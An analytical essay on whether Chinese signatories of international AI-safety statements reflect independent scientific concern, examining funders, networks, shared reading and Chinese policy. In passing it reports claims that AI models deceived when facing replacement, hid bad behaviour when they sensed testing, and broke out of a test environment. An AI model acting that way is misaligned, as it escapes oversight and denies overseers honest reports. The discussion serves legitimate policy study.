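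These students were not AI researchers, and they had to give their WeChat IDs to be paid, which may have made some of them answer cautiously. But many of China's future researchers and officials will come from these two universities, and Yao, Xue Lan and Ya-Qin Zhang all teach at Tsinghua. If the signatories' views were common there, we might expect more than 17 per cent to agree. Tsinghua students, who said they knew more about AI than Peking students, were also less likely to think AI would ever surpass human intelligence.

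The wider Chinese public is optimistic too. Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, where more than 85 per cent of Chinese respondents thought AI was more beneficial than harmful, compared with less than 45 per cent of Americans. As with the researchers, these figures don't show how many respondents think a catastrophe is possible.

### A state think tank's ranking

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, has taken a position between the signatories and the sceptics. In a 58-page report of November 2025, it proposed ranking risks by their severity, their likelihood and the maturity of the technology. According to Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, CAICT accepts that human-level AI could escape control and that the harm would be very severe. But it considers this unlikely in the near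 term, so it ranks the risk as a medium-to-low priority, below leaks of data from chatbots. It also recommends long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

According to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, the authors include people from the industry and public security ministries, so the ranking is a better guide to officials' thinking than to scientists' opinions. CAICT's tests seem to have shifted in the same direction. Its first safety benchmark, from April 2024, covered whether models sought power or were hostile to humanity, but an update a year later reported only on hallucination (made-up answers).

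Other official bodies are more concerned. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing worry about loss of control in a roadmap from China's most influential AI standards body. The two documents are compatible, because concern can grow and still be a fairly low priority. Someone who agreed with CAICT could sign a warning that AI "may" pose an existential risk and still object to spending a third of a research budget on that risk.

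### What the lists can show about each country

We can infer little about general opinion from a short list of signatories, as a rough calculation shows. O'Donovan and colleagues identified 165,226 people who had recently published AI papers. If 8 per cent of them work in China, as in the team's sample, that is about 13,000 people. If 3 per cent of those worry about existential risk more than anything else, that is about 400. The IDAIS organisers needed only 25 Chinese signatories, so they could have filled every list from that minority, even if it numbered only 100. They could also have filled the lists if everyone in the profession were worried.

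The lists are more informative about the most eminent scientists, because there are fewer of them to choose from. Yao is China's only Turing Award winner, so his signature shows that the concern isn't limited to marginal figures in China. But organisers have good reason to seek out famous people who agree with them, so we can't infer that most other senior Chinese scientists would sign.

For Western countries, the surveys are a better guide to researchers' views than the lists of signatories. They suggest that a typical researcher in 2023 or 2024 thought extinction was possible but unlikely, and worried more about what people would do with AI. The signatories probably differ from their colleagues mainly in how much weight they give to the possibility of extinction. For China, we have the lists, a survey of students and indirect evidence about people who may have emigrated, but little evidence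 of what engineers at DeepSeek or Alibaba think. This is enough to say that some leading Chinese scientists share the concern, but not that Chinese scientists in general do.

All of this fieldwork is also at least two years old, and opinion can move quickly. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060, and in the 2023 survey that date moved up to 2047. Their median probability for extremely bad outcomes stayed at 5 per cent, the same as in 2016, so expecting faster progress does not necessarily make researchers more afraid.

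The most direct check would be to ask a random sample of the signatories' colleagues whether they agree with a sentence the signatories signed. Pollsters have tested the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction this way, though not on researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 70 per cent of 1,001 American voters agreed with it in July 2023, as did about 40 per cent of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024. An anonymous survey in Chinese could put the same sentence to researchers at Chinese universities and companies who have recently published papers. If most of them agreed, the signatories would be speaking for their colleagues at least on that point.

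## What the signatories have in common

Agreement among even a small minority of scientists could be good evidence if they had reached their views separately. But at least five things could have influenced both the Chinese and Western signatories of the IDAIS statements: the meetings themselves, the organisers and their donors, time spent in the United States, Western writing about AI risk, and personal ties. Some of these apply to nearly all the signatories but explain little about what they believe, while others explain more but apply to fewer people.

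### One text for each meeting

Each IDAIS statement came out of one meeting. The talks in Beijing and Shanghai each ended in a statement, and in Venice, according to IDAIS, the first day's discussions became the basis of the text. In Shanghai, a group settled on the sentence saying that some AI systems undermine human control, and each person then decided whether to sign, so the 32 signatures are not 32 separate assessments of the evidence.

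This common cause applies to every signatory and fully explains their shared wording. For example, the Ditchley statement of October 2023 called AI safety "a global public good". According to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), several Chinese institutions published a paper making the same argument in July 2024, with Xue Lan as its lead drafter. Two months later Xue signed the Venice statement, which has "global public good" in its title. Someone who found the idea in both the Chinese paper and the Venice statement might count two sources, although some of the same people were behind both.

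The drafting process explains much less about what the signatories believe. People who attended a meeting did not have to sign its statement, as Zhou Bowen's absence from the Shanghai list shows. It is reasonable to treat each statement as a single report that a number of people were willing to accept.

### Organisers and donors

FAR.AI organised the first meeting with the Ditchley Foundation and CHAI, the Berkeley centre that Stuart Russell founded, according to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk helped develop the meeting and went on to found the Safe AI Forum. The Forum began as a "fiscally sponsored" project of FAR.AI, an arrangement in which a charity receives and manages money for a group without charitable status. It separated in the second half of 2024, as FAR.AI explains in *Advancing global action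 to minimize extreme AI risks*. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, who signed the first three statements, joined the Forum's board in a personal capacity, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025).

Two foundations have published grants to the Forum. Good Ventures lists two, totalling $1,167,513, for the Forum's work on AI policy. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker and one of the largest funders of work on AI risk, recommended both. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026, specifically for the dialogues. The grants that Open Philanthropy recommended therefore make up nearly three quarters of the published total. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is also a principal supporter of FAR.AI, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*.

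IDAIS says that the Safe AI Forum takes no money from corporate AI laboratories. If so, the statements are harder to explain as advertising for companies that want their products to sound powerful. But people who think a few rich donors are behind the alarm can still object, because the largest known donor is one of those they have in mind.

The records don't show who paid for which meeting. Packard's money came too late for the first three, and money for at least the first two probably passed through FAR.AI. The Chinese co-hosts may have paid for rooms, meals or travel, but none appears to have published what it spent, so we can't tell whether they shared the costs equally or only lent their names and buildings.

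There is also no sign that the donors paid scientists to sign. Yao, Xue and Zeng Yi have senior posts at Chinese institutions and don't depend on the Forum for a living. The donors' main influence is probably over who attends and what they discuss. Safe AI Forum's *Our mission* gives the Forum's purpose as global coordination that "minimizes extreme AI risks", so its meetings start from the assumption that such risks exist. This creates a selection effect among all the signatories, Chinese and Western. It could explain why these 58 people are on the lists, but not why they held their opinions before they were invited.

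### Concordia AI

Concordia AI, the Beijing consultancy, has done more than most groups to connect the two sides, though it did not organise the IDAIS meetings. Its founder, Brian Tse, told The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI* that he studied at Tsinghua, became an affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group that began at Oxford, and advised OpenAI in about 2019 on how to release its early language models. He then returned to Beijing, worked with BAAI on a set of ethical principles, and founded Concordia. The consultancy now advises Chinese government bodies, takes part in committees that write national standards, and helps AI companies design safety procedures.

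Concordia also brought Western arguments to Chinese audiences directly. In a 2022 forum post, *Does China have AI alignment resources/institutions?*, jskatt asked what material existed in Mandarin. A Concordia analyst replied that the group had just finished China's first lecture series on AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. The group had also translated several English works to publicise the lectures. The six speakers the analyst named all worked in the United States or Britain. One of them, Max Tegmark, signed the Ditchley statement the following year.

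The people who connect the two countries also tend to have ties to the same institutions. Heide studied Chinese AI policy at GovAI before he ran the Safe AI Forum (FAR.AI, *Fynn Heide*). Tse is still a GovAI affiliate and sits on the safety committee of China's AI Industry Alliance (GovAI, *Brian Tse*). Tse's colleague Kwan Yee Ng is an affiliate of the Oxford group that co-hosted the London meeting (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *Kwan Yee Ng*).

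Concordia AI describes itself in *AI Safety in China #1* as independent and says that no government or political group funds it. It does not name its donors or clients there, so a reader can't tell whether it shares a funder with the Safe AI Forum. If it does, one donor would have supported both the meetings and the group that taught the subject in Beijing.

Concordia probably explains little of the agreement among the senior signatories, since at least one of them, Huang Tiejun, was writing about superhuman AI before Concordia existed. It may have influenced students and younger researchers more. Much of what English speakers know about Chinese AI safety comes from its newsletter and annual reports, so a journalist who checks a Chinese signatory's claim against Concordia's account of Chinese opinion is not using a wholly separate source.

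### Careers in the United States

Several of the most frequent Chinese signatories spent years in America. Yao earned doctorates at Harvard in 1972 and the University of Illinois in 1975. He stayed in America until 2004, when, according to Sheehan, he returned to China as a dean at Tsinghua. Xue earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and taught in Washington before returning to China in 1996. Ya-Qin Zhang finished his doctorate at George Washington University in 1989 and worked in American research laboratories for the next decade. Zhang HongJiang of BAAI worked at Hewlett-Packard's laboratory in California in the 1990s.

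They probably didn't learn their fears abroad. All four had settled back in China well before 2014, when the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, the book that did most to spread the argument that advanced AI could escape control. They did bring home fluent English, a reputation among Western scientists, and Western standards for judging technical work. Those are good reasons for an organiser to invite someone. They also make it more likely that the signatories meant the same thing by the sentences they signed, which is Miller's first condition for trusting a consensus.

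Younger signatories could have come across the arguments abroad. He Tianxing, who signed in Venice, did his doctorate at MIT in the early 2020s, when AI risk was a familiar subject on American campuses. But Zeng Yi and Huang Tiejun built their careers in China and have been among the most outspoken. Scientists can therefore develop the concern without spending time in America, and time there doesn't explain it well in the older signatories.

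IDAIS lists people's jobs but not where they studied, so a proper count for all 25 Chinese signatories would require their individual CVs.

### Western books and papers

Shared reading is a more serious common cause, because people can take the argument itself from what they read. In 2021 Huang and Gao Wen, with several colleagues, published a paper on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level abilities across most tasks. Its central argument, as Sheehan describes it, is that an AGI might improve itself repeatedly until it far surpassed people, and that without countermeasures the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". He notes that these claims were already familiar in the international debate. According to the Concordia analyst who replied to jskatt, the paper bases its summary of possible solutions on Bostrom's book and also cites Tegmark's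 *Life 3.0* and a well-known American paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Huang, Gao and their colleagues wrote that China had paid too little attention to AGI safety and should study the international discussion.

In the same year, Huang and Zhang HongJiang endorsed the Chinese translation of *Human Compatible*, Russell's book about keeping AI under control, and Zhang discussed it with Russell at a conference in China. Three years later BAAI, where Huang and Zhang had senior positions, hosted the second IDAIS meeting, and all three men signed the statement. They would still have agreed if Russell's argument had a flaw that all three missed.

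Singer and colleagues give the fullest account of how such ideas spread. They trace Chinese concern about catastrophic risks to a small group of technical experts in the late 2010s, before most of the joint statements. International events, especially the extinction statement of May 2023 and the Bletchley summit that November, then made the subject respectable in Chinese policy circles. They call this an example of how ideas from abroad can "naturally diffuse" into a different political system.

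Their clearest examples concern institutions. Tegmark's remarks at a BAAI conference in June 2024 led several Chinese panellists to say they would like China to have its own AI safety institute. In February 2025, the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing research bodies, announced itself in Paris as China's counterpart to the British and American institutes. A launch document mentions evaluation, research and standard-setting, which largely match the British institute's three original functions. After one Chinese company joined the safety commitments made in Seoul in 2024, a Chinese industry alliance wrote a domestic version that seventeen companies signed.

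This is good evidence that China imported forms of organisation, but weaker evidence about what individual scientists believe, since a government can copy an institute simply because other countries have one. Singer and colleagues profile four people, Yao, Xue, Fu Ying and Zeng, as builders of the association, and all four have signed more than one IDAIS statement. They helped bring the ideas in, so the spread of those ideas through Chinese policy does not independently confirm their judgement.

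Gao helped write the 2021 paper, yet by 2024 he was describing AGI as a distant possibility while Yao wanted urgent action. So reading Bostrom does not lead everyone to the same conclusion, and Yao's agreement with his Western colleagues was not guaranteed. But Gao and Yao disagreed about timing, and Gao had accepted the basic argument in the paper. Shared reading therefore remains the strongest reason to doubt that the Chinese and Western signatures are separate evidence that AI could escape control.

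### Colleagues and repeated meetings

The Chinese signatories are also closely connected to one another. Seventeen people based in China signed at least one of the first three statements. Six worked at Tsinghua: Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Xue, Fu, Tang Jie and He Tianxing. Three others held senior positions at BAAI. Two more ran companies whose chief scientists were Tsinghua professors: Zhang Peng of Zhipu, where Tang is chief scientist, and Tian Tian of the AI security company RealAI. In total, eleven of the seventeen had a link to Tsinghua or BAAI, both in Beijing.

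Even people who count China as a separate source therefore can't treat its seventeen signatories as seventeen independent sources. A Tsinghua professor may know much more about Yao's opinion than about Bengio's, and may find it harder to refuse a request from Yao. This dependence would exist even without any contact between Chinese and Western scientists.

The leading figures had met often. Sheehan reports that in June 2023, four months before Ditchley, BAAI held a full day of talks on AI safety with prominent Chinese computer scientists and their Western peers. Tegmark took part in Concordia's lectures, the Ditchley meeting and BAAI's 2024 conference, and joined Xue on the Sanders panel in April 2026. That July, Bengio, Zhou Bowen and Xue spoke at a Concordia forum in Shanghai, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*.

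Friends can make each other more accurate. Bengio might explain an experiment to Xue, or Yao might find a gap in Russell's reasoning. But friendship also makes people reluctant to refuse when a friend asks them to sign. Both effects should be strongest among conveners and repeat signatories. Many of the Chinese scientists who signed only once may hardly have known the Westerners on the list.

### Signs of separate thinking

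The most prominent Chinese signatories appear to have taken an interest in AI risk before the IDAIS meetings began in October 2023, so the meetings probably did not create their concern.

| Signatory | Time in the United States | Earliest known public interest in AI safety or control |
|---|---|---|
| Huang Tiejun | None known | Article on superhuman AI, 2015 |
| Fu Ying | None known | Led work on principles for safe and controllable AI, 2019 |
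| Zeng Yi | None known | Beijing AI Principles, 2019 |
| Andrew Yao | About thirty years, to 2004 | Public talks from about 2020 |
| Zhang HongJiang | Part of the 1990s | Endorsed Russell's book, 2021 |
| Xue Lan | Doctorate and teaching, to 1996 | Chaired the committee that issued China's AI ethical norms, 2021 |
| Ya-Qin Zhang | Doctorate, then ten years in laboratories | Signed the extinction statement, May 2023 |

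All seven dates are earlier than the first IDAIS meeting, so these people can't have got the idea from the meetings. The three who spoke up first have no known career in America, which is some evidence against the view that American training produced the concern. But seven people are a small sample, and earlier remarks in Chinese may have been missed. The dates don't rule out Western books as a source, since even Huang's article, the earliest of the seven, appeared a year after Bostrom's book.

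Karson Elmgren, who also co-wrote the Carnegie study, examines Huang's article in Logogram. Huang argued that nothing fundamental prevented engineers from copying the workings of the human brain in hardware or software. He argued that such machines would have faster components than people, could run without rest, and could improve themselves. He expected the world to know by 2025 whether machines could surpass human beings. Unlike Huang's argument, the usual Western one does not depend on copying the brain.

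But Huang's conclusion in 2015 was mostly hopeful. He thought a "super brain" might be less narrow-minded than humanity and that people might merge into it, though he admitted that it "remains to be seen" whether such a brain would be an angel or a devil. The confident prediction of catastrophe appeared six years later, in the paper that drew on Bostrom. Huang seems to have decided for himself that superhuman machines were possible, but much of his case for expecting disaster seems to have come from abroad. Only his belief that such machines are possible therefore gives the joint statements independent support.

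Elmgren is also unimpressed by much of the reasoning in the 2021 paper. Its three sources of risk are models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and "uncontrollability of consciousness". These roughly match a classification that Western researchers had already published. The paper uses "consciousness" in one place for the human ability to learn quickly from few examples, and elsewhere for whatever makes a machine evade control. It proposes evolutionary algorithms, which improve a program by random variation and selection, as a "feasible route" to giving AI human values. In the next paragraph, it calls this extremely difficult and says the only way is to simulate an entire human brain.

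This confusion reduces what the paper adds to Bostrom's book, because authors who contradict themselves from one paragraph to the next might also have missed a mistake in Bostrom's argument. Most of the confusion is about remedies, though, and the paper could be wrong about those and still be right about the danger. Elmgren finds similar problems in the work of Zhou Bowen, whose scheme for classifying safety methods puts closely related techniques at different levels. Zhou has also called for a balance between safety and capability, which he draws as a 45-degree line on a graph. METR, an American group that tests AI models, had published a similar graph shortly before.

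Zhang Bo of Tsinghua is a better example of a concern that developed in China. He divides the history of AI into rule-based systems, which were too rigid, and systems that learn from data, which are hard to explain, easy to fool and hard to control. He hopes a third generation will combine the strengths of both. He also believes intelligence and control inherently conflict, because a machine needs some freedom and initiative to become intelligent. Neither these views nor his complaint that people had already lost control of existing networks depends on a machine improving itself until it surpasses humanity.

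Zhang has had outside influences too. He spent two years at the University of Illinois early in his career, and he is chief scientist of RealAI, which sells products for securing AI systems and so gains from public worry about them. He later warned of catastrophe if machines develop "subjective consciousness", which Elmgren thinks means something like goals and plans of their own. Even so, he is probably the clearest case of a senior Chinese scientist with his own reasons for concern about control, though he isn't on the early IDAIS lists.

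In Zeng Yi's case, home-grown concern is harder to separate from imported ideas. He researches brain-inspired AI and led work on the 2019 Beijing AI Principles, which encouraged research into the risks of superintelligence four years before the first IDAIS meeting. But BAAI issued those principles, and they are probably the ones Tse helped to develop soon after advising OpenAI. What looks like early Chinese thinking may therefore already have been influenced by Western ideas.

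### Andrew Yao as an example

Yao is the Chinese scientist whom Western writers cite most often on AI risk, and all five common causes apply to him to some degree. He helped convene the dialogues, and his institute co-hosted the 2025 meeting, so he was always likely to sign. Donors to the Safe AI Forum helped pay for the dialogues, but there is no published evidence that they paid Yao.

Yao's American career gave him standing with Western colleagues, but it ended ten years before Bostrom's book. Sheehan dates Yao's first public references to AI safety to about 2020 and says they became more frequent and urgent in 2023. By 2020 the main Western arguments had been available for years, and Yao almost certainly knew of them, but no published account shows what he had read or who persuaded him. By the end of 2023 he had written a paper with Bengio, Hinton and Russell, and in China he was working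 alongside Xue and Fu.

He also seems to think for himself. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, he compared advanced AI to a new species and said that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Singer and colleagues quote the speech. No IDAIS statement goes nearly that far, so he wasn't just repeating a text he had agreed to. His remark a year later about AI's lack of theoretical guarantees also drew on his own field, the theory of computation.

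Yao is therefore best seen as a highly qualified person who checked other people's argument. He could probably have found a serious flaw if there were one, so his agreement is worth more than that of a signatory who trusted the organisers, though less than if he had reached the conclusion independently. His many signatures count as one opinion, which he seems to have formed by about 2020. A transcript of those first talks would be the most useful missing document, because it would show whether he started from the theory of computation or from Bostrom's work.

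## What Chinese and Western politics reward scientists for saying

Shared reading and old friendships can lead scientists into the same honest mistake. Politics, by contrast, can give them a reason to sign a warning they only half believe, or to keep quiet about one they fully believe. Officials in both China and the United States have changed their attitudes to AI risk since 2023, so how much a scientist risked by signing depended on where they lived and when they signed.

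### Testimony against interest

A mechanic who tells a customer that her car needs new brakes may be right, but he also earns money if she believes him. She has more reason to trust him if he says the brakes are fine, because he loses the job by saying so. American courts generally refuse second-hand testimony, but for a similar reason they may accept a report of what an absent person said if the remark could have cost that person money or led to prosecution.

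A reward for signing makes scientists who aren't convinced of the risk more likely to sign. Most convinced scientists would have signed anyway, so the likelihood ratio falls towards 1, and a signature becomes weaker evidence that the signer is convinced. A penalty raises the ratio if it deters the unconvinced more than the convinced. It usually will, because someone who expects a catastrophe has a reason to accept the penalty.

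Scientists who speak against their own interests are more likely to be honest, but they are no better informed, so their agreement can't rule out a flaw in Bostrom's argument that everyone missed. Political pressure is also evidence of honesty only when it discourages the specific claim a scientist makes. If a government lets scientists say that AI is dangerous but dislikes hearing that the country should slow down, a scientist who says only that AI is dangerous has taken no risk.

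### The official line in China

Chinese officials were writing about human control of AI before any of the joint statements. In September 2021 the committee that Xue Lan chaired issued ethical norms in which it told developers to keep AI under human control at all times. China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023 on the day the Ditchley meeting opened, used almost the same words. But officials could use this language without taking a view on runaway machines. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies explains in *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a DigiChina forum of China specialists, that "control" in Chinese AI policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese technology.

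Officials first described AI escaping control in the AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2024, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, supervised the work. The drafters wrote that they could not rule out future AI acquiring resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware and competing with people for control. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* credited the framework with "substantial treatment of frontier AI risks", but Sheehan, speaking on ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, called it "super high level and very light" on such subjects.

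In the second version, released a year later, the drafters added a scenario in which AI makes a sudden leap in intelligence before seeking power, and a principle of "preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the regulator's website connected the principle with threats to human survival. Sheehan and Singer note that the drafters also suggested circuit breakers and one-click controls for extreme situations. But the framework isn't binding, and it covers nearly thirty risks without making clear which matter most. When Sheehan asked people involved what the new material on safety meant, they told him the subject was on the agenda but they didn't yet know what they thought about it.

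Official statements became firmer in 2026. In January, at a Politburo study session on future technologies in general, Xi raised the danger of losing control. In May, regulators named "operational loss of control" as a security risk in guidelines for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. On 17 July, Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that measures against loss of control were needed, which Arcesati describes as his first known mention of that risk for AI specifically. He asked for laws, monitoring, early warnings and emergency response systems to "ensure that AI is always under human control", according to *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The phrase about human control had been used in 2021, but now the country's leader was asking for laws and systems to enforce it.

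A third version of the framework followed in September. According to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), it covers autonomous agents and recursive self-improvement, in which AI upgrades itself.

The *Qiushi* essay, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青, 2026), appeared on 16 November, signed Qing Yuan. Qing wrote that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraint, and that AI might develop goals people did not expect and could even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet. Some readers, though, may take it as the journal's own view and not a change of policy.

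The warning takes up one sentence of a long essay. Elsewhere the author discusses deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, export controls and the shortage of computing power in poor countries. The author also advises governments to begin cooperating on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief. The editors apparently stood by the sentence about human survival, because the journal's website, 求是网, repeated it word for word eleven days later in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026).

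### Growth and the attacks on American calls to slow down

None of this was a request to build AI more slowly. Xi made four points in his July speech. The first was that countries should seize a "rare, historic opportunity" by encouraging open-source AI and applying the technology across the economy, and the second was about control. He valued China's core "smart economy" industries at 1 trillion yuan or more. The current Five-Year Plan makes adopting AI a main development strategy, and local governments offer AI companies funding and cheaper rent. Sheehan and Singer judged in October 2025 that China gave opportunities more weight than risks "in both rhetoric and practice".

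China's state press was hostile when Amodei published his essay on 12 September 2026 calling for a slowdown. The *Global Times*, a state-backed tabloid, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" (The Straits Times, *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI*, 2026). An expert quoted in the tabloid called Amodei's language "hostile" and "groundless" (Global Times, *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*, 2026). A few days later, its reporters accused American executives of trying to keep their market dominance, but accepted that there were "legitimate safety concerns around AI" (Global Times, *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown*, 2026).

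It's hard to tell which part of Amodei's essay caused the offence. Stan (2026) points out in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and the equipment to make them, and that he wanted to keep democracies as far ahead of autocracies as possible. Chinese editors would probably have attacked those proposals in an essay about any subject. Within days of the essay, the regulator's experts released their new framework with its section on self-improving AI. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI saw more common ground between Amodei and the Chinese government than people might assume.

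A July article on *Qiushi*'s website shows how a Chinese writer could take loss of control seriously and stay within the official line. *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (钟, 2026), signed Zhong Yan, describes how OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into Hugging Face. It quotes both Hinton's fears and LeCun's doubts, and reports that more and more people consider the risk real. It then blames America's market-led approach for the accident and rules out refusing to develop AI.

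By the second half of 2026, a Chinese scientist could safely warn that AI might escape control, and might please officials by adding that American companies were careless. Calling for China to slow down was probably riskier, especially in language like Amodei's.

### Which signatures came before the line was settled

The table sets the main documents beside the official mood in both countries.

| Period | Officials in China | Officials in the United States | What scientists signed |
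|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to August 2024 | Asked for human control but had published no loss-of-control scenario | Pressed Beijing to discuss AI safety | Pause letter, extinction statement, Ditchley, Beijing |
| September to December 2024 | Published the first loss-of-control scenario | Still favoured talks on AI safety | Venice |
| 2025 | Had AI safety on the agenda but no settled view | Mocked AI safety | Shanghai, superintelligence statement |
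| January to June 2026 | Xi raised loss of control over future technologies | Took the subject more seriously from about April | London |
| July to December 2026 | Xi, the new framework and *Qiushi* all warned about AI escaping control | Trump called extinction fears a "hoax", then spoke of "joint guardrails" | No IDAIS statement |

The Ditchley and Beijing statements and the earlier open letters came first. Sheehan explains that from 2021 to 2023 the Chinese authorities were mainly worried about information, and so regulated recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and chatbots. They had no published position on whether AI might cause human extinction. Elmgren argues in Logogram that Chinese intellectuals have considerable freedom to comment on their own subjects in such periods, and that what they say is some indication of what they think.

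Officials also seem to have paid limited attention to the academics. *Geopolitechs*, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, reported in *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* that scholars were debating AI governance intensely while the government had grown cautious, and that many of the debates had little influence on policy. If so, the early signatories were probably not repeating an official position, since the government did not yet have one.

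But little pressure to sign doesn't mean there was pressure not to. Huang Tiejun endorsed a six-month pause in 2023 and still chaired BAAI years later. Gao Wen publicly doubted that human-level AI was near, so scientists could apparently speak on either side. Officials responded enthusiastically to the proposals at the Beijing meeting in March 2024, which gave ambitious scientists a mild reason to take part. The early Chinese signatures therefore deserve roughly the weight they would have if politics had played no part, without the extra weight given to statements people make against their own interest.

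It is harder to tell whether the Venice signatories were ahead of Chinese policy. The regulator's framework came out on 9 September 2024, the day after the meeting closed, but party leaders had already called in July for a system to supervise AI safety. Signatories who advised the government may have known the framework was coming.

The superintelligence statement of October 2025 is the best candidate for a Chinese endorsement made against political pressure, because Yao and the other Chinese signatories asked for a prohibition while the government was promoting AI in every industry. Still, a ban on superintelligence would leave factories and hospitals free to use ordinary AI. It might also have done little harm to Chinese companies at the time, as jacquesthibs has the impression that these companies believe in human-level AI but not in superintelligence. Within three months, the Communist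 Party's main newspaper gave one of the signatories, Zeng Yi, space to explain the danger, so signing can't have been a serious offence.

### The China AI Safety and Development Association

Some signatories later became China's representatives on AI safety. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which launched in Paris in February 2025, lists seven leaders: Fu Ying, Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Zeng Yi, Zhou Bowen, Wei Kai of the state think tank CAICT, and the Tsinghua computer scientist Xu Wei. At least the first four have signed IDAIS statements.

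AI Frontiers suggests that building the association from existing institutions let the government promote several centres of expertise without choosing between them. The association uses a Tsinghua address and telephone number. In its first year it had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese. An official from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, has confirmed that the government backs the association.

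The association's main job is to represent China in international discussions. Many observers had read the party's July 2024 decision as promising a body that would test advanced models in China. Some of the association's member institutions run such tests, but it was not set up to do much work of its own.

In the association's founding document, its members call for agreed limits that would trigger an early alarm about AI posing "catastrophic or existential risks". This wording is close to that of the first two IDAIS statements. Fu, Yao, Xue and Zeng had all signed IDAIS statements before the association existed, so they probably brought their existing concern to an official document rather than simply adopting it as part of their role.

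Their later signatures should count for less as evidence, because someone who represents China abroad on AI safety would find it awkward to refuse a joint statement on the subject. This applies to Yao's signatures in Shanghai and London. Zeng had another official connection by November 2025, when he and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge co-led a report for the World Internet Conference, which the Chinese internet regulator organises. They warned of risks to "even human survival", according to AI Safety in China. Zeng had been giving similar warnings for years, but by then he was giving them through the regulator's conference.

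### Messages for foreign ears

Some Americans suspect that Chinese warnings about AI are insincere and meant for foreign audiences. At a congressional hearing in 2025, Thomas Mahnken of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank, said he suspected that "there is no parallel conversation going on" in China about AI's risks. He was less afraid of the technology than of America hampering itself while China moved ahead.

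Elmgren's evidence counts against Mahnken's view, which implies that foreigners would hear a good deal of alarm and Chinese audiences very little. Most of Elmgren's sources are in Chinese and on local platforms, and many are speeches to entirely Chinese audiences that nobody promoted in English or in foreign media. He writes that if the speakers meant to fool foreigners, they did it very incompetently, because their main effect was on opinion at home.

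This answers Mahnken well but defends the joint statements less well. Elmgren's article covers Huang, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo, and only Huang of the three is on the early IDAIS lists. It shows that a Chinese conversation exists, but not that all 25 Chinese signatories take part in it. CnAISDA has no Chinese website, so it does look like a body for foreign audiences.

Zeng's interview allows a more direct test, because editors published it in both languages. *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (彭 and 曾, 2026) appeared in the *People's Daily* on 9 January. Peng Fei (彭), a commentator on the paper, began by asking Zeng (曾) why so many prominent people had signed the October statement on superintelligence. Zeng replied that current models had resorted to deception when faced with replacement, and had hidden bad behaviour when they detected that they were being tested. He named loss of control and failed alignment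 as the central risks, and thought that today's training on human feedback would probably not work on a superintelligence. He concluded that it would be better to slow down a little than to lead humanity into irreversible danger.

On 12 February, China Daily, the state's English-language newspaper, published excerpts as *Superintelligence development* (Zeng, 2026). The English version keeps the advice to slow down and the doubts about human feedback, but omits the experiments on deception and the sentence naming the central risks. It also adds a disclaimer that the views are not necessarily the newspaper's. Chinese readers therefore saw the more alarming version, a month earlier. The editors may have cut the text only for length, but editors who wanted to frighten foreigners would be unlikely to remove the most frightening evidence.

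The interview also shows what made such warnings acceptable. Peng complained that some developed countries had the accelerator pressed to the floor. Zeng praised Chinese governance proposals and said developed countries with advanced technology had a greater duty to show restraint. Zeng may believe this, but a Chinese scientist who wanted to publish a warning in the *People's Daily* would have had good reason to say it either way.

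Sheehan and Singer also asked whether the 2025 framework was meant for a foreign or a domestic audience, and concluded that it was mainly for people in China. The drafters released it during a domestic cybersecurity week rather than at the United Nations the week after, and Chinese standards bodies had quickly turned the first version into technical standards. Some evidence pointed to a foreign audience, since the drafters also issued an English translation and cited China's global initiative.

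### Slowing down the United States

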